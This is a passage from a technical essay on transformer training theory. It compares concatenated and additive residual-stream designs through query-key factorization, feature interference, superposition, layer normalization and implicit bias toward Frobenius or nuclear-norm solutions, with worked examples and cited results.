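In a full attention layer with small random weights, queries and keys are delayed further. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analyse a one-layer transformer with an MLP in which every weight starts at a random value of typical size ε. The output is at first a product of the value matrix and the two MLP matrices, so it has size ε³. The attention scores have size ε², which softmax turns into nearly uniform attention weights, so the scores' effect on the output is of order ε⁵. With ε = 0.01, that effect is 10,000 times smaller than the output.

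The value and MLP matrices therefore grow first, while the query and key matrices hardly change. Chen and Luo prove that, to leading order, the early dynamics contain no query or key term. Their analysis of the second stage also assumes that the other weights have almost settled. In this stage, the query and key matrices start to grow and, when rescaled to constant size, approach low-rank matrices.

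Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, find a similar order in a model that is closer to the ones compared here. It has trained embeddings, one softmax attention layer with separate Q and K, an output matrix and no value matrix, and it learns to predict a Markov chain. The embeddings and output matrix grow first, and all the embedding vectors line up along a single direction u. Training then approaches a stationary point at which the model predicts the overall token frequencies whatever the input. Near this point, queries and keys follow

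dQ/dt = c uuᵀK and dK/dt = c uuᵀQ

for a positive constant c. They grow exponentially from their initial size ε, so they take a time of about ln(1/ε)/c to reach a size of 1.

The gradient that multiplies K in the first equation is the one that a merged matrix A would receive directly. At the same point, A would therefore follow dA/dt = c uuᵀ, so the point is stationary for the factored model but not for the merged one. The merged matrix would reach a size of 1 after a time of about 1/c. The factored model takes about 4.6 times as long for ε = 0.01 and about 9.2 times as long for ε = 0.0001.

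Some delays in this model have causes other than Q and K. The first stage occurs because the product of the embeddings and the output matrix starts near zero. A concatenated transformer with fixed one-hot inputs replaces that product with W_O alone, which starts learning immediately. Later in training, the model of Chen, Lin and colleagues concentrates its attention on the most frequent token, then changes in the embeddings weaken this focus. Fixed inputs would also rule out that mechanism.

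### What a concatenated transformer with separate queries and keys would share

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to A. If gradient flow trains Q and K separately, then A = QKᵀ changes at the rate

dA/dt = −(GKKᵀ + QQᵀG)

whether the layer adds or appends its output. The slow start and the learning of one direction after another therefore don't require an additive stream. The table sorts the differences found so far by their source.

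| Difference from the usual concatenated model | Source | With separate Q and K in a concatenated transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention never trains if Q and K start at zero | Product QKᵀ | Also occurs |
| Plateaus lengthen as the initial weights shrink | Product QKᵀ, in addition to other products | Also occurs |
| Training learns directions one at a time | Small heads and small initial weights | Can also occur |
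| Low loss with weak attention on informative tokens | Factored output and value matrices | Expected only if the model also trains V |
| Embeddings align before attention grows | Trained embeddings | Does not occur with fixed one-hot inputs |

Separate queries and keys would also weaken the main advantage of the appended stream for proofs. In the first layer, Q has rows for tokens (Q_tok) and rows for positions (Q_pos), and K divides in the same way. The position-position block of A is Q_posK_posᵀ, and the token-position block is Q_tokK_posᵀ. Because both contain K_pos, the gradient of Q_tok grows as K_pos grows to encode which position is the parent. The token-position block, which the task doesn't need, then becomes easier to change. This is the same coupling as between ab and ac in the previous section, and it arises even though tokens and positions have separate coordinates. A version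 of Nichani and colleagues' proof with separate Q and K would have to control this coupling, unless it fixed the unwanted rows at zero.

However, merging Q and K while keeping V separate does not reduce a concatenated transformer to the single weight in the first table. Goel and colleagues show that for very long sequences of independent Gaussian tokens with mean zero and covariance Σ, softmax attention maps a token x to VΣAᵀx, where V is the value matrix and A is the merged attention matrix. Because V and A are still multiplied together, the loss has a saddle where both are zero.

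In a concatenated transformer with one layer, the part of W_O that multiplies the head's output takes V's place. If this part and A both start at zero, neither changes during training on such data, because uniform attention averages the tokens to zero and this part of W_O therefore gets zero gradient. Nichani and colleagues could start all their matrices at zero because uniform attention in their task yields the token frequencies of the sequence, which already help the prediction. Whether the usual concatenated model has a saddle at zero therefore depends on the data as well as on its parameterization.

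## What happens when features share dimensions?

Separate query and key matrices would slow down a concatenated transformer too, so to isolate the effect of adding the outputs, we can give both models a merged attention matrix and freeze the embeddings. The only remaining difference is whether each feature has its own coordinates. One reason Nichani and colleagues give for using the concatenated design is that added outputs overlap, which limits how much the stream can store. Overlap also affects how training changes the attention scores. The derivations and examples below are our own unless we name a source.

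### How one update spreads to other scores

A feature here is anything the stream represents with its own vector, such as a token or a position. As before, these vectors are the columns of Z, and Ã = ZᵀAZ is the concatenated matrix that matches A. Each entry of Ã is the score for one pair of features.

Write ∇ for the gradient of the loss with respect to Ã. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to A is Z∇Zᵀ, so gradient flow moves A at the rate −Z∇Zᵀ. Multiplying by Zᵀ on the left and Z on the right gives

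dÃ/dt = −M∇M, where M = ZᵀZ.

M is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the feature vectors. The concatenated transformer follows dÃ/dt = −∇ instead. If the feature vectors are orthonormal (length 1 and perpendicular to each other), M is the identity and the two rules are the same. Because Ã depends linearly on A, they also agree under gradient descent with any step size.

Now suppose that two features have vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.2, and that the gradient pushes only the first entry of Ã. The additive transformer then changes all four entries in the proportions

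M [1, 0; 0, 0] M = [1, 0.2; 0.2, 0.04].

Entries that share one feature with the target change by 0.2 times as much as the target does, and the entry that shares neither changes by 0.2², or 0.04, times as much. Updating one feature pair disturbs others because their vectors overlap, an effect called interference.

In the hidden-graph task, for example, training should raise the score between position i and its parent j. If the vector for token s overlaps with the vector for position i by 0.2, the same update raises the score between token s and position j by a fifth as much. Every later position that contains s then attends more to position j, whether or not j is its parent. The reduced model prevents this by fixing the token-position block at zero.

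*Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) proves a closely related formula. The model is a single matrix W that stores pairs of inputs and outputs, such as countries and their capitals. It scores output j for input i as u_jᵀWe_i, where the vectors e_i and u_j are fixed. The gradient from each training example changes the score of every other pair by an amount that depends on the overlaps between their input vectors and between their output vectors. In matrix form this is again −M∇M, except that inputs and outputs have separate Gram matrices. The paper's result is for an output matrix with cross-entropy loss, while the formula above applies the same algebra to attention scores.

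Overlap changes the path training takes, but doesn't by itself create new points where training can get stuck. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, M has an inverse, so M∇M is zero only when ∇ is zero. Training an additive transformer with frozen embeddings and one trained attention matrix therefore stops only where training the concatenated one would also stop.

### When overlap changes the leader

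Changing the route can change which position gets the most attention. Suppose a position can attend to three candidates, and the loss gradient gives them signals of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, which could be the mutual-information values from the earlier proof. If attention starts uniform, the softmax subtracts their mean of 0.8, which leaves 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, up to a common factor.

To keep the example small, we fix the query position and ignore overlaps among query features, so only the Gram matrix of the three keys matters. The first two keys are perpendicular, and the third overlaps with the first by 0.2 and with the second by −0.2.

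| Candidate | Signal | First update with orthonormal keys | First update with overlapping keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 − 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.30 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.28 |

Lowering the third candidate's score also lowers the first's and raises the second's, so the second leads even though the first has the stronger signal. A proof that relies on the parent's score growing fastest would fail at this step.

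But this example covers only the first step and doesn't show that training fails. If we hold the three signals fixed and follow gradient flow, the first candidate regains the lead once attention on the third has fallen from 33 to about 23 percent, and eventually gets nearly all the attention. In a full transformer, other weights would be training in the meantime and might adapt to the temporary leader.

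Cabannes and colleagues prove that a similar recovery occurs in their memory model with two inputs. Let the inputs have frequencies p₁ and p₂ and an overlap of α. The margin mᵢ is the score of the correct answer for input i minus the score of the wrong one. Each step changes the first margin in proportion to

p₁/(1 + e^(m₁)) − αp₂/(1 + e^(m₂)),

and the second by the same expression with the indices swapped. With frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25 and an overlap of 0.95, the first step from zero weights changes the margins in the proportions +0.51 and −0.46. The frequent input "erases" the rarer one, as Cabannes and colleagues put it. This happens whenever αp₁ is larger than p₂, so with an overlap of only 0.2 the first input would have to be more than five times as common.

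Later the frequent input's gradient shrinks because the model already predicts it well, and the rarer input catches up. Both margins eventually become positive. Under gradient flow, the difference between them approaches ln(p₁/p₂), or 1.1 in this example. This limit doesn't depend on the overlap, so orthogonal inputs end with the same gap. But overlap slows the later growth of the average margin by a factor of 1 − α, so an overlap of 0.95 causes a twentyfold delay.

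Large steps make the temporary damage much worse. If the frequencies and overlap stay the same and the output vectors are orthonormal, the first step at a learning rate of 10 raises the loss from 0.69 to at least 1.16. With perpendicular inputs, any learning rate gives perfect accuracy after one step.

### Blocks that share the same weights

In a two-layer transformer, addition also ties together scores that a concatenated transformer trains independently, as the conversion formula showed. If the first layer has one head with value matrix V, the features that head copies have the vectors VZ. If A is now the second layer's attention matrix, the matching concatenated matrix has four blocks, ZᵀAZ, ZᵀAVZ, (VZ)ᵀAZ and (VZ)ᵀAVZ, which share one A and one V.

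Elhage and colleagues call products of this kind "virtual weights". They combine the matrix one layer uses to write to the stream with the matrix a later layer uses to read from it. Elhage and colleagues used them to interpret trained models, but the products also show which scores have to change together during training.

An induction head needs only ZᵀAVZ, which compares the current token with the token copied to an earlier position. The smallest possible example has one feature and a stream with one coordinate. Z is then 1, and A and V are numbers a and v, so the four blocks are a, av, av and av². The table shows how fast each block changes when a and v are both 0.5 and the gradient pushes only the second block, with strength 1.

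| Block | Comparison (query with key) | Concatenated | Additive, one coordinate | Additive, two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZᵀAZ | Original with original | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ZᵀAVZ | Original with copy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (VZ)ᵀAZ | Copy with original | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (VZ)ᵀAVZ | Copy with copy | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

In the one-coordinate stream, training can't increase the useful block without increasing the others. The first block does the most obvious harm, since it makes the last token attend to earlier copies of itself instead of to the tokens that followed them.

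The last column describes a stream with a second, empty coordinate. V copies the feature from the first coordinate to the second with strength 0.5, and the only nonzero entry of A compares the first coordinate with the second. Even if every entry of A and V is trainable, the other three blocks don't change. The extra coordinate gives each comparison its own entry of A.

If only A trains, the general rule is the earlier formula with the Gram matrix of all the features, including the copies:

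[ZᵀZ, ZᵀVZ; ZᵀVᵀZ, ZᵀVᵀVZ].

Getting the identity would require orthonormal original features, copies perpendicular to the originals, and copying that preserves lengths and angles. A value matrix that writes to an unused part of the stream can meet the last two requirements, but a small random one can't. If it shrinks every copy to a tenth of the original's length, the bottom-right block has diagonal entries of 0.01. The score between an original feature and a copy then changes 100 times more slowly during training than in the concatenated transformer.

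The dependence on V remains even with extra width. If the second layer uses copied tokens for one comparison and copied positions for another, a change in V that helps the token comparison can alter the position comparison. In the two-coordinate example, this dependence had no effect only because the other entries of A were zero.

### How much width is enough?

Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about ±1/√d, so overlaps shrink as the stream gets wider. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) uses this fact to treat weight matrices as memories that store pairs of embeddings. It also notes that the inputs to a transformer's weight matrices are often sums of embeddings. Retrieving one item from such a sum also picks up a little of the others.

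Small individual overlaps can still add up. With n features, a push on one entry of Ã affects all n² entries. Adding the squares of all the unintended changes gives, on average, about

(1 + (n − 1)/d)² − 1

times the square of the intended change. The table applies this to the 30 token and position features of the earlier example and takes the square root of the total.

| Width of the stream | Typical overlap of two features | Combined unintended change, relative to the intended one |
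|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 | 1.69 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

A 30-wide stream could hold 30 orthonormal features without interference. With random embeddings of that width, however, changing one feature's score disturbs the other scores more than it changes the intended one. At a width of 300, a typical overlap is only 0.06, but the combined disturbance is still almost half the intended change. Treating the concatenated stream as a very wide additive one, as Muşat and colleagues do, therefore requires the width to be large compared with the number of features.

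Later layers add copied features, which makes this harder. But many entries of Ã may never affect a prediction. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the token embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the layers room to write to the others. A typical head also uses only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use different ones. This doesn't show that gradient descent finds such an arrangement from random weights.

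Interference is more damaging when items differ in frequency, because a small share of a common item's large update can exceed a rare item's own update. In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) measure this effect in a memory matrix with random Gaussian embeddings of width d. Item i has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. They count an item as recovered if its correct answer gets the highest score.

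The first gradient step from zero weights raises the correct score of item i by about its frequency pᵢ. But it also gives item i some of the score meant for each frequent item j, about pⱼ/√d. The step recovers an item only if its frequency exceeds about 1/√d times that of the most frequent item, so it recovers about d^(1/(2α)) items, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10,000 and α = 1.5, that is about 20 items. With orthonormal embeddings of the same width, one step would recover all 10,000.

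Muon, the spectral optimizer described earlier, recovers about d^(1 + 1/(2α)) items in its first step, or roughly 200,000 in this example. It can recover more items than there are dimensions because it boosts the weaker directions of the gradient, which carry the information about rare items. In simulations with 100,000 items, Kim and colleagues found that the number recovered grew with d at rates that agree with both formulas. Muon can thus reverse much of the harm from interference. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, does so more reliably. Stretching the embedding distribution in some directions removes some of Muon's advantage but doesn't affect how many items Newton's method recovers.

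The figures of 20 and 10,000 items are for a single step. Kim and colleagues also analyse several steps, using a simplified gradient that drops each item once the model has recovered it. In the example, plain gradient descent recovers about 20, 460 and 10,000 items after one, two and three steps. From there, both optimizers follow the same growth rule and approach the limit of about d² items. In this analysis, interference delays learning but doesn't prevent it. The simplified gradient is a heuristic, and Kim and colleagues leave the exact dynamics as a conjecture.

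Evidence from transformers is more limited. Cabannes and colleagues trained three matrices of a simplified two-layer transformer to copy a token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, with 64 possible tokens. The margins oscillated during training, especially with large steps, and a stream of width 128 converged faster than one of width 64. Cabannes and colleagues attribute the faster convergence to more nearly orthogonal embeddings. But changing the width also changes the number of weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

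### More features than dimensions

If a stream has fewer dimensions than features, the features can't all be perpendicular. Some must overlap, and reading one also picks up any overlapping features that are active on the same input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied networks that represent more features than they have dimensions and called this superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds to the definition that a decoder must still be able to read each feature to within a given tolerance.

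Language models need superposition just to store their vocabularies. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that vocabularies contain 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, while the stream has only a few thousand dimensions. A concatenated transformer with one-hot inputs avoids superposition because it has at least one coordinate for every token.

When features outnumber dimensions, M has no inverse, so the additive transformer may stop where the concatenated one would keep improving. Suppose n feature vectors of length 1 are spread evenly across a d-dimensional stream. M removes every direction outside a d-dimensional space and multiplies the rest by n/d. M multiplies the gradient on both sides, so the additive step keeps only d² of the n² directions and scales each by (n/d)². With ten features per dimension, it keeps 1 percent of the directions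 and amplifies them 100-fold. A faster start at the same learning rate would therefore not show that the additive transformer learns the task better.

Chen, Chen and colleagues trained a model that uses the same kind of product. It computes WᵀBWx from 1,024 features x, adds a trained bias and applies a ReLU. The random matrix W compresses the features to K dimensions and stays fixed, so training changes only B and the bias. The target multiplies each feature separately by a fixed importance. In the comparison without compression, W is the identity. The compressed and uncompressed models correspond to ZᵀAZ and a freely trained Ã, although neither contains attention.

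Without compression, training learns the features one after another, starting with the most frequent. If feature i's frequency is proportional to i^(−a) and all features are equally important, the loss falls with training time t like t^(−(a−1)/a). For a = 1.1, the exponent is 0.09, so ten times as much training reduces the loss by 19 percent. With compression, the loss fell roughly like 1/t in the middle of training, whatever the frequencies, so ten times as much training in that phase reduces it by about 90 percent. After the same amount of training, the uncompressed model had learned about 400 features completely and the rest hardly at all, while the compressed model had partly learned all 1,024.

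If attention behaved the same way, a narrow additive transformer might not pass through the separate stages of a concatenated one. But the models compared here differ in more than their number of dimensions, because only the compressed one has the bias and the ReLU. Chen, Chen and colleagues stress that the 1/t rule appears only with those additions. Their linear analysis explains why features might learn together, because when averaged over random choices of W, every direction in the compressed space receives the same mixture of features and so learns at the same speed. For a = 1.1, however, the most frequent feature accounts for about 18 percent of activations, so its direction should still learn much faster in any particular model.

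Compression also raises the final loss, which levels off at a value that falls roughly like K^(−1.3) as the number of dimensions K grows, while the uncompressed model can reach zero. Overlap also changes which weights minimize the loss, as well as how training reaches them. Cabannes and colleagues found that in their memory model, with only three inputs in two dimensions, the weights that minimize cross-entropy can misclassify the most frequent input, even though other weights would make fewer errors.

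When the embeddings are also trained, M changes too. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that important features end up almost perpendicular, while less important ones overlap more. This suggests that the concatenated model may be a better guide to how scores develop between common features than between rare ones. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' experiments, letting W train made little difference to the speed of learning, and the loss still fell roughly like 1/t in the middle of training.

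Theorists often avoid these difficulties by assuming orthogonal features. For example, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) gives each item an embedding orthogonal to all the others and uses as many dimensions as there are items. Such a model can be additive in form, but like the concatenated transformer, it has no interference between items.

### How layer normalization couples features

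Layer normalization couples features even when their vectors are perpendicular, because it rescales each token's vector as a whole. Pre-Norm, the common version, does this before each attention layer. Elhage and colleagues omit this step because neighbouring weights can absorb everything in it except the variable scaling. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, argue that the variable scaling matters.

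Suppose a token's vector x is the sum of a position part and a token part. An attention head that reads only the position part gets

x_position / |x_position + x_token|,

so what it reads depends on the token too. If the position part has length 3 and a perpendicular token part has length 1, the result has length 0.95. If training increases the token part's length to 4, the result shrinks to 0.6, although the position part hasn't changed.

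Menary and colleagues prove that Pre-Norm keeps such parts independent only if each has a constant length and all are perpendicular. One-hot vectors meet this condition in the first layer. If the token and position vectors instead have length 1 and a dot product of 0.2 for one token and −0.2 for another, their sums have lengths 1.55 and 1.26. Pre-Norm divides by these lengths, so the first token's scores fall by about 18 percent relative to the second's, even if A ignores the token part. This effect adds to the interference in the −M∇M formula, which assumes no normalization.

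To estimate how much this matters, Menary and colleagues artificially changed the lengths of query, key and value vectors in transformers trained to add numbers. Changes of up to 10 percent caused about 1 percent of sharply focused attention patterns to switch to a different token. The experiment measures sensitivity in trained models, but not how often normalization itself causes such changes or how it affects the order of learning. Menary and colleagues expect a fully trained model to handle the interference on familiar data, but suggest problems are more likely during training or on unfamiliar inputs.

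Menary and colleagues also tested a version that normalizes queries, keys and values after the model computes them. This version requires only that the parts be linearly independent. It performed about as well as Pre-Norm on familiar problems but worse on unfamiliar ones. Pre-Norm may have a compensating benefit. Without normalization, a key exactly halfway between two others always gets the average of their scores, so it can never score higher than both. According to other work they cite, putting all vectors on a sphere prevents this.

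Appending outputs still leaves features coupled through the vector's length. In a concatenated transformer with one-hot inputs, every vector entering the first layer has length √2. The first layer appends a weighted average of these vectors, which is longer when attention is more focused. With 10 tokens that each occur twice in 20 positions, the final position's vector has length 1.47 after uniform attention and 2 after attention to a single position. If the second layer normalizes its input, this change in attention shrinks the original token's component by about a quarter.

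## Do the two models prefer different solutions?

Overlapping features change the path of training, but two models can follow different paths and still learn the same function. Whether they do depends partly on how many solutions fit the data. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has input (1, 2) and target 1. Any weights (w₁, w₂) with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit this example perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4). With these three pairs of weights, the model predicts 1, 0 and 0.2 for the new input (1, 0).

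The loss is zero in all three cases, so the choice between them depends on the training algorithm. Every gradient here is a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero moves along that direction and ends at (0.2, 0.4), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that if gradient descent reaches a perfect fit in a linear model with a loss such as the squared error, it reaches the one closest to its starting weights. Researchers call such a preference among equally good solutions an implicit bias.

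A different parameterization of the same functions can have a different bias. Suppose we write each weight as a difference of two squares, wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², and train a and b from small values. Gradient descent then approximately minimizes |w₁| + |w₂|. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Woodworth and colleagues (2020), among others. In the example, minimizing |w₁| + |w₂| gives (0, 0.5), which ignores the first input.

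Concatenated and additive transformers are also two parameterizations of the same functions, at least when the additive stream is wide enough. Calculations below without a named source are our own.

### Two norms for one attention matrix

The best-studied case in attention is the choice between one merged matrix A and separate matrices Q and K. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values. If a matrix has singular values 2 and 0, both norms are 2. If the singular values are both √2, the Frobenius norm is still 2 but the nuclear norm is 2.83. Preferring a small nuclear norm therefore favors low rank, meaning few nonzero singular values.

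The nuclear norm appears because Q and K are multiplied as QKᵀ. For numbers a and b with ab = w, the smallest value of ½(a² + b²) is |w|. Similarly, for matrices Q and K with QKᵀ = A, the smallest value of ½(‖Q‖² + ‖K‖²), using Frobenius norms, is the nuclear norm of A. Keeping Q and K small therefore keeps the nuclear norm of QKᵀ small.

In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) connect these norms to training. They study one layer of softmax attention with fixed value and output weights. Each training sequence has a label of 1 or −1 and one optimal token, whose value pushes the output furthest toward the label. The loss falls as that token gets more attention. Softmax never puts all the attention on one token, so the trained weights can keep growing forever. The bias concerns the direction in which they grow.

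Suppose we require the optimal token in every sequence to score at least 1 more than each other token. Many matrices may meet this requirement. The favoured direction is that of the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm when attention is merged, and the smallest nuclear norm when queries and keys are separate. Minimising a norm under this kind of requirement is called a support vector machine (SVM) problem, after a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin.

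The evidence for these two claims differs in strength. For both parameterizations, Tarzanagh and colleagues consider the weights with the lowest loss up to a given size, and prove which direction these weights approach as the size limit grows. Gradient descent need not follow that path. They prove convergence of gradient descent itself only for the merged matrix, and rely on experiments for separate matrices. Sheen and colleagues later proved convergence for gradient flow on Q and K, under strict conditions.

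| Trained weights | Favoured norm | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Frobenius | Tarzanagh and colleagues: growing norm budget | One optimal token per sequence, which some A can separate from the rest |
| A | Frobenius | Tarzanagh and colleagues: gradient descent | Also a large start near a suitable direction, or a favourable first step and later steps that stay in a given region |
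| Q and K | Nuclear | Tarzanagh and colleagues: growing norm budget | Same as in the first row |
| Q and K | Nuclear | Sheen and colleagues: gradient flow | Also equal values for all non-optimal tokens, a low initial loss, a limiting direction, and either diagonal matrices or a start aligned with specially structured data |

For non-diagonal matrices, Sheen and colleagues assume that the queries of different sequences are perpendicular and each query is parallel to its optimal token. Random starting weights don't satisfy the alignment condition. Their theorem therefore shows that the nuclear-norm bias can arise from training itself, but it doesn't cover how people usually train transformers.

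### Three known scores and one unknown

A small example shows how the two norms lead to different predictions. Suppose the training data require three entries of a 2 × 2 score matrix to be 1 and leave the fourth free:

A = [1, 1; 1, x].

The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0. The nuclear norm is √((x − 1)² + 4) for x up to 1 and 1 + x for larger x, so it is smallest at x = 1. At x = 1 the completed matrix has rank one, because its second row repeats the first.

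Gradient descent on the merged matrix never changes x, since no training example involves it. With separate matrices, x is the dot product of the second row of Q and the second row of K. Training changes that row of Q to fit A₂₁ and that row of K to fit A₁₂, so x changes too. The table shows where gradient flow ends when the loss is squared error on the three known entries. All three runs start from the same score matrix, 0.01 times the identity.

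| Trained weights | Starting weights | Final x |
|---|---|---|
| A | A = 0.01I | 0.01 |
| Q and K | Q = 0.1I, K = 0.1I | 1.00 |
| Q and K | Q = 0.001I, K = 10I | 0.01 |

The first two runs compute the same function at the start and fit the same data, yet they give opposite answers for the unseen pair. As shown earlier, keys as large as those in the third run make training almost the same as training A directly. Separate matrices alone therefore don't produce the nuclear-norm bias. Gunasekar and colleagues note that, for squared error, even the theory for small weights is exact only as the starting weights and the step size approach zero.

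The starting weights matter less for losses that keep falling as the scores grow, such as cross-entropy on data that the model can separate perfectly. For a matrix of the form UUᵀ and the exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent on U approaches a stationary point of the nuclear-norm problem from any full-rank start. The result assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. It describes the end of training, so it doesn't bound how long a lopsided start could affect the weights.

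The example carries over to attention if each entry of A is the margin by which a query's score for the correct token in a pair exceeds its score for the incorrect one. There are two queries and two pairs of tokens, and training includes three of the four combinations. Requiring a margin of at least 1 on those three gives the same two solutions as before. On the fourth combination, the merged model's margin stays at zero however large its weights become, so it splits its attention equally between the two tokens. The nuclear-norm solution has the same margin there as on the training combinations, so its attention moves to the correct token as the weights grow. The norm-budget theorem covers this case, but the gradient-flow theorem doesn't, because one query appears in two training sequences.

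### When the two norms agree

Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that the rank of both solutions is at most the number of training sequences. With one sequence, both matrices have a single nonzero singular value, so the two norms are equal and select the same solution. The same is true if every training sequence has the same query z. The loss then depends only on the vector of scores that A assigns to z, and under either norm the smallest matrix that produces this vector has rank one. An experiment in which the model always predicts from the same final token could therefore fail to show a difference between the parameterizations.

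Linear networks show a similar contrast. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee et al., 2018) compares two kinds of network that can both represent every linear function with one output. For separable data and exponential loss, it assumes that training succeeds and settles into a fixed direction. Fully connected networks of any depth then end with the same classifier as a single weight vector trained directly. Convolutional networks, which apply one filter at every position, favour classifiers with few active frequencies. With L layers, their implicit penalty raises the size of each frequency component to the power 2/L and sums the results, so deeper networks favour sparse solutions more strongly.

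Depth has no effect on the fully connected networks because a weight vector, viewed as a matrix with one column, has only one singular value. An attention matrix usually has many, so this exception rarely applies. For longer products in an additive transformer, such as EᵀQ₂K₂ᵀV₁E, the convolutional result suggests that the preference for low rank is even stronger than it is for QKᵀ. But the analogy is loose because these products share factors.

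Whether merging Q and K changes the preferred solution also depends on head size. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) puts a Gaussian prior on the queries and keys and derives the prior this implies for QKᵀ. The resulting penalty on QKᵀ resembles the squared Frobenius norm for small singular values and the nuclear norm for large ones. If a head has many more dimensions than the stream, the typical singular values are small enough for the Frobenius range, and merging Q and K is harmless according to this analysis. In practice, heads have far fewer dimensions than the stream. The analysis doesn't model gradient descent, but it agrees with the training results that merging usually changes the preferred solution.

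Both transformers may also share a bias toward concentrated attention. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) studies a model that multiplies a value matrix by a softmax and trains the values and scores together. Gradient flow tends to concentrate attention on few tokens, even when spreading it more evenly could give the same predictions. The scores in this model are trained directly, so the effect doesn't require separate Q and K. It may well occur in a concatenated transformer, where W_O plays the role of the values.

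### Missing facts about known people

The three-out-of-four pattern also appears in an experiment on factual knowledge. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris. The missing entry is whether Raul speaks French. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer linear attention model on such facts, once with separate output and value matrices and once with a single matrix in place of their product. They prove that the two versions are equally expressive if the inner dimension is large enough.

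The data covered 80 people, four for each of 20 pairs of linked answers, such as a city and its language. For each pair, the training set gave the first answer for all four people but the second for only one. Both versions reached zero training loss. The version with separate matrices also reached zero loss on the missing answers, while the merged version failed to generalize.

The same two norms explain this result in theory. With fixed attention, the merged version approaches the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which gives every possible language the same score for Raul. The other version approaches a stationary point of the nuclear-norm problem. When the margin on the training facts is 1, the optimal solution to that problem scores the correct answer above the others by at least √(m_train/m_test) or 1, whichever is smaller. For each pair, m_train is the number of people with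 both answers in training, and m_test is the number with only the first. If m_train is 1 and m_test is 3, the bound is about 0.58.

The merged version still fails when the attention weights are trained too. Huang and colleagues prove that, from a symmetric start, its test loss never falls below ln 20 (about 3.0), the loss of a uniform guess among the 20 answers. They conclude that theorists should be cautious about merging matrices just because this leaves expressivity unchanged.

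Like the merged version, the usual concatenated transformer has a separate output-matrix weight for every combination of copied token and answer. Its stream also contains the final token's own coordinates, but these carry no information about Raul because the final token in this task is always the same end marker. Given this result, a one-layer concatenated transformer with the same attention should leave the missing answers undecided, while an ordinary additive one could infer them.

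The inference isn't always desirable, because the nuclear-norm solution links any two answers that occur together, whether or not one is a reason for the other. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on invented associations, such as one between a country and a programming language, and found that the models extended these to new people as well. Those experiments didn't compare parameterizations, so they don't show that separate matrices caused the errors.

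### What overlap adds to the bias

Adding outputs to a shared stream changes the bias even when both models merge Q and K and freeze their inputs. With feature vectors Z, Gram matrix M = ZᵀZ and scores Ã = ZᵀAZ as in the previous section, we can solve for A if Z is invertible and get

‖A‖_F = ‖M^(−1/2) Ã M^(−1/2)‖_F.

Favoring small A in the additive transformer therefore means favoring scores Ã that are small in the weighted norm ‖M^(−1/2)ÃM^(−1/2)‖_F. The corresponding norm in the concatenated transformer is the unweighted ‖Ã‖_F. The two norms are equal for every possible Ã only if the features are orthonormal. The nuclear norm changes in the same way, because A and M^(−1/2)ÃM^(−1/2) have the same singular values.

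This agrees with the general theory. The rule dÃ/dt = −M∇M has a fixed preconditioner, and Gunasekar and colleagues show that for linear models such a rule leads to the perfect fit closest to the starting point in the corresponding weighted norm.

The weighting tends to make the additive transformer give overlapping features similar scores. For example, suppose two features have length 1 and an inner product of 0.2. M then has an eigenvalue of 1.2 in the direction that treats the features alike and 0.8 in the direction that contrasts them. The part of Ã that treats them alike for both queries and keys counts for 1/1.2, or about 0.83, times its size, while the part that contrasts them for both counts for 1/0.8, or 1.25, times its size.

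In the example with three known scores, an overlap of c between the two features changes the smallest-norm value of the unknown score from 0 to 2c − c². The table also gives the value that minimizes the nuclear norm of A.

| Overlap c | Unknown score, Frobenius norm | Unknown score, nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0 (as in the concatenated transformer) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 1 |

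With merged attention and squared error, gradient descent from A = 0 converges exactly to the values in the middle column if its steps are small enough. A modest overlap of 0.2 thus moves the answer more than a third of the way from one parameterization's solution to the other's.

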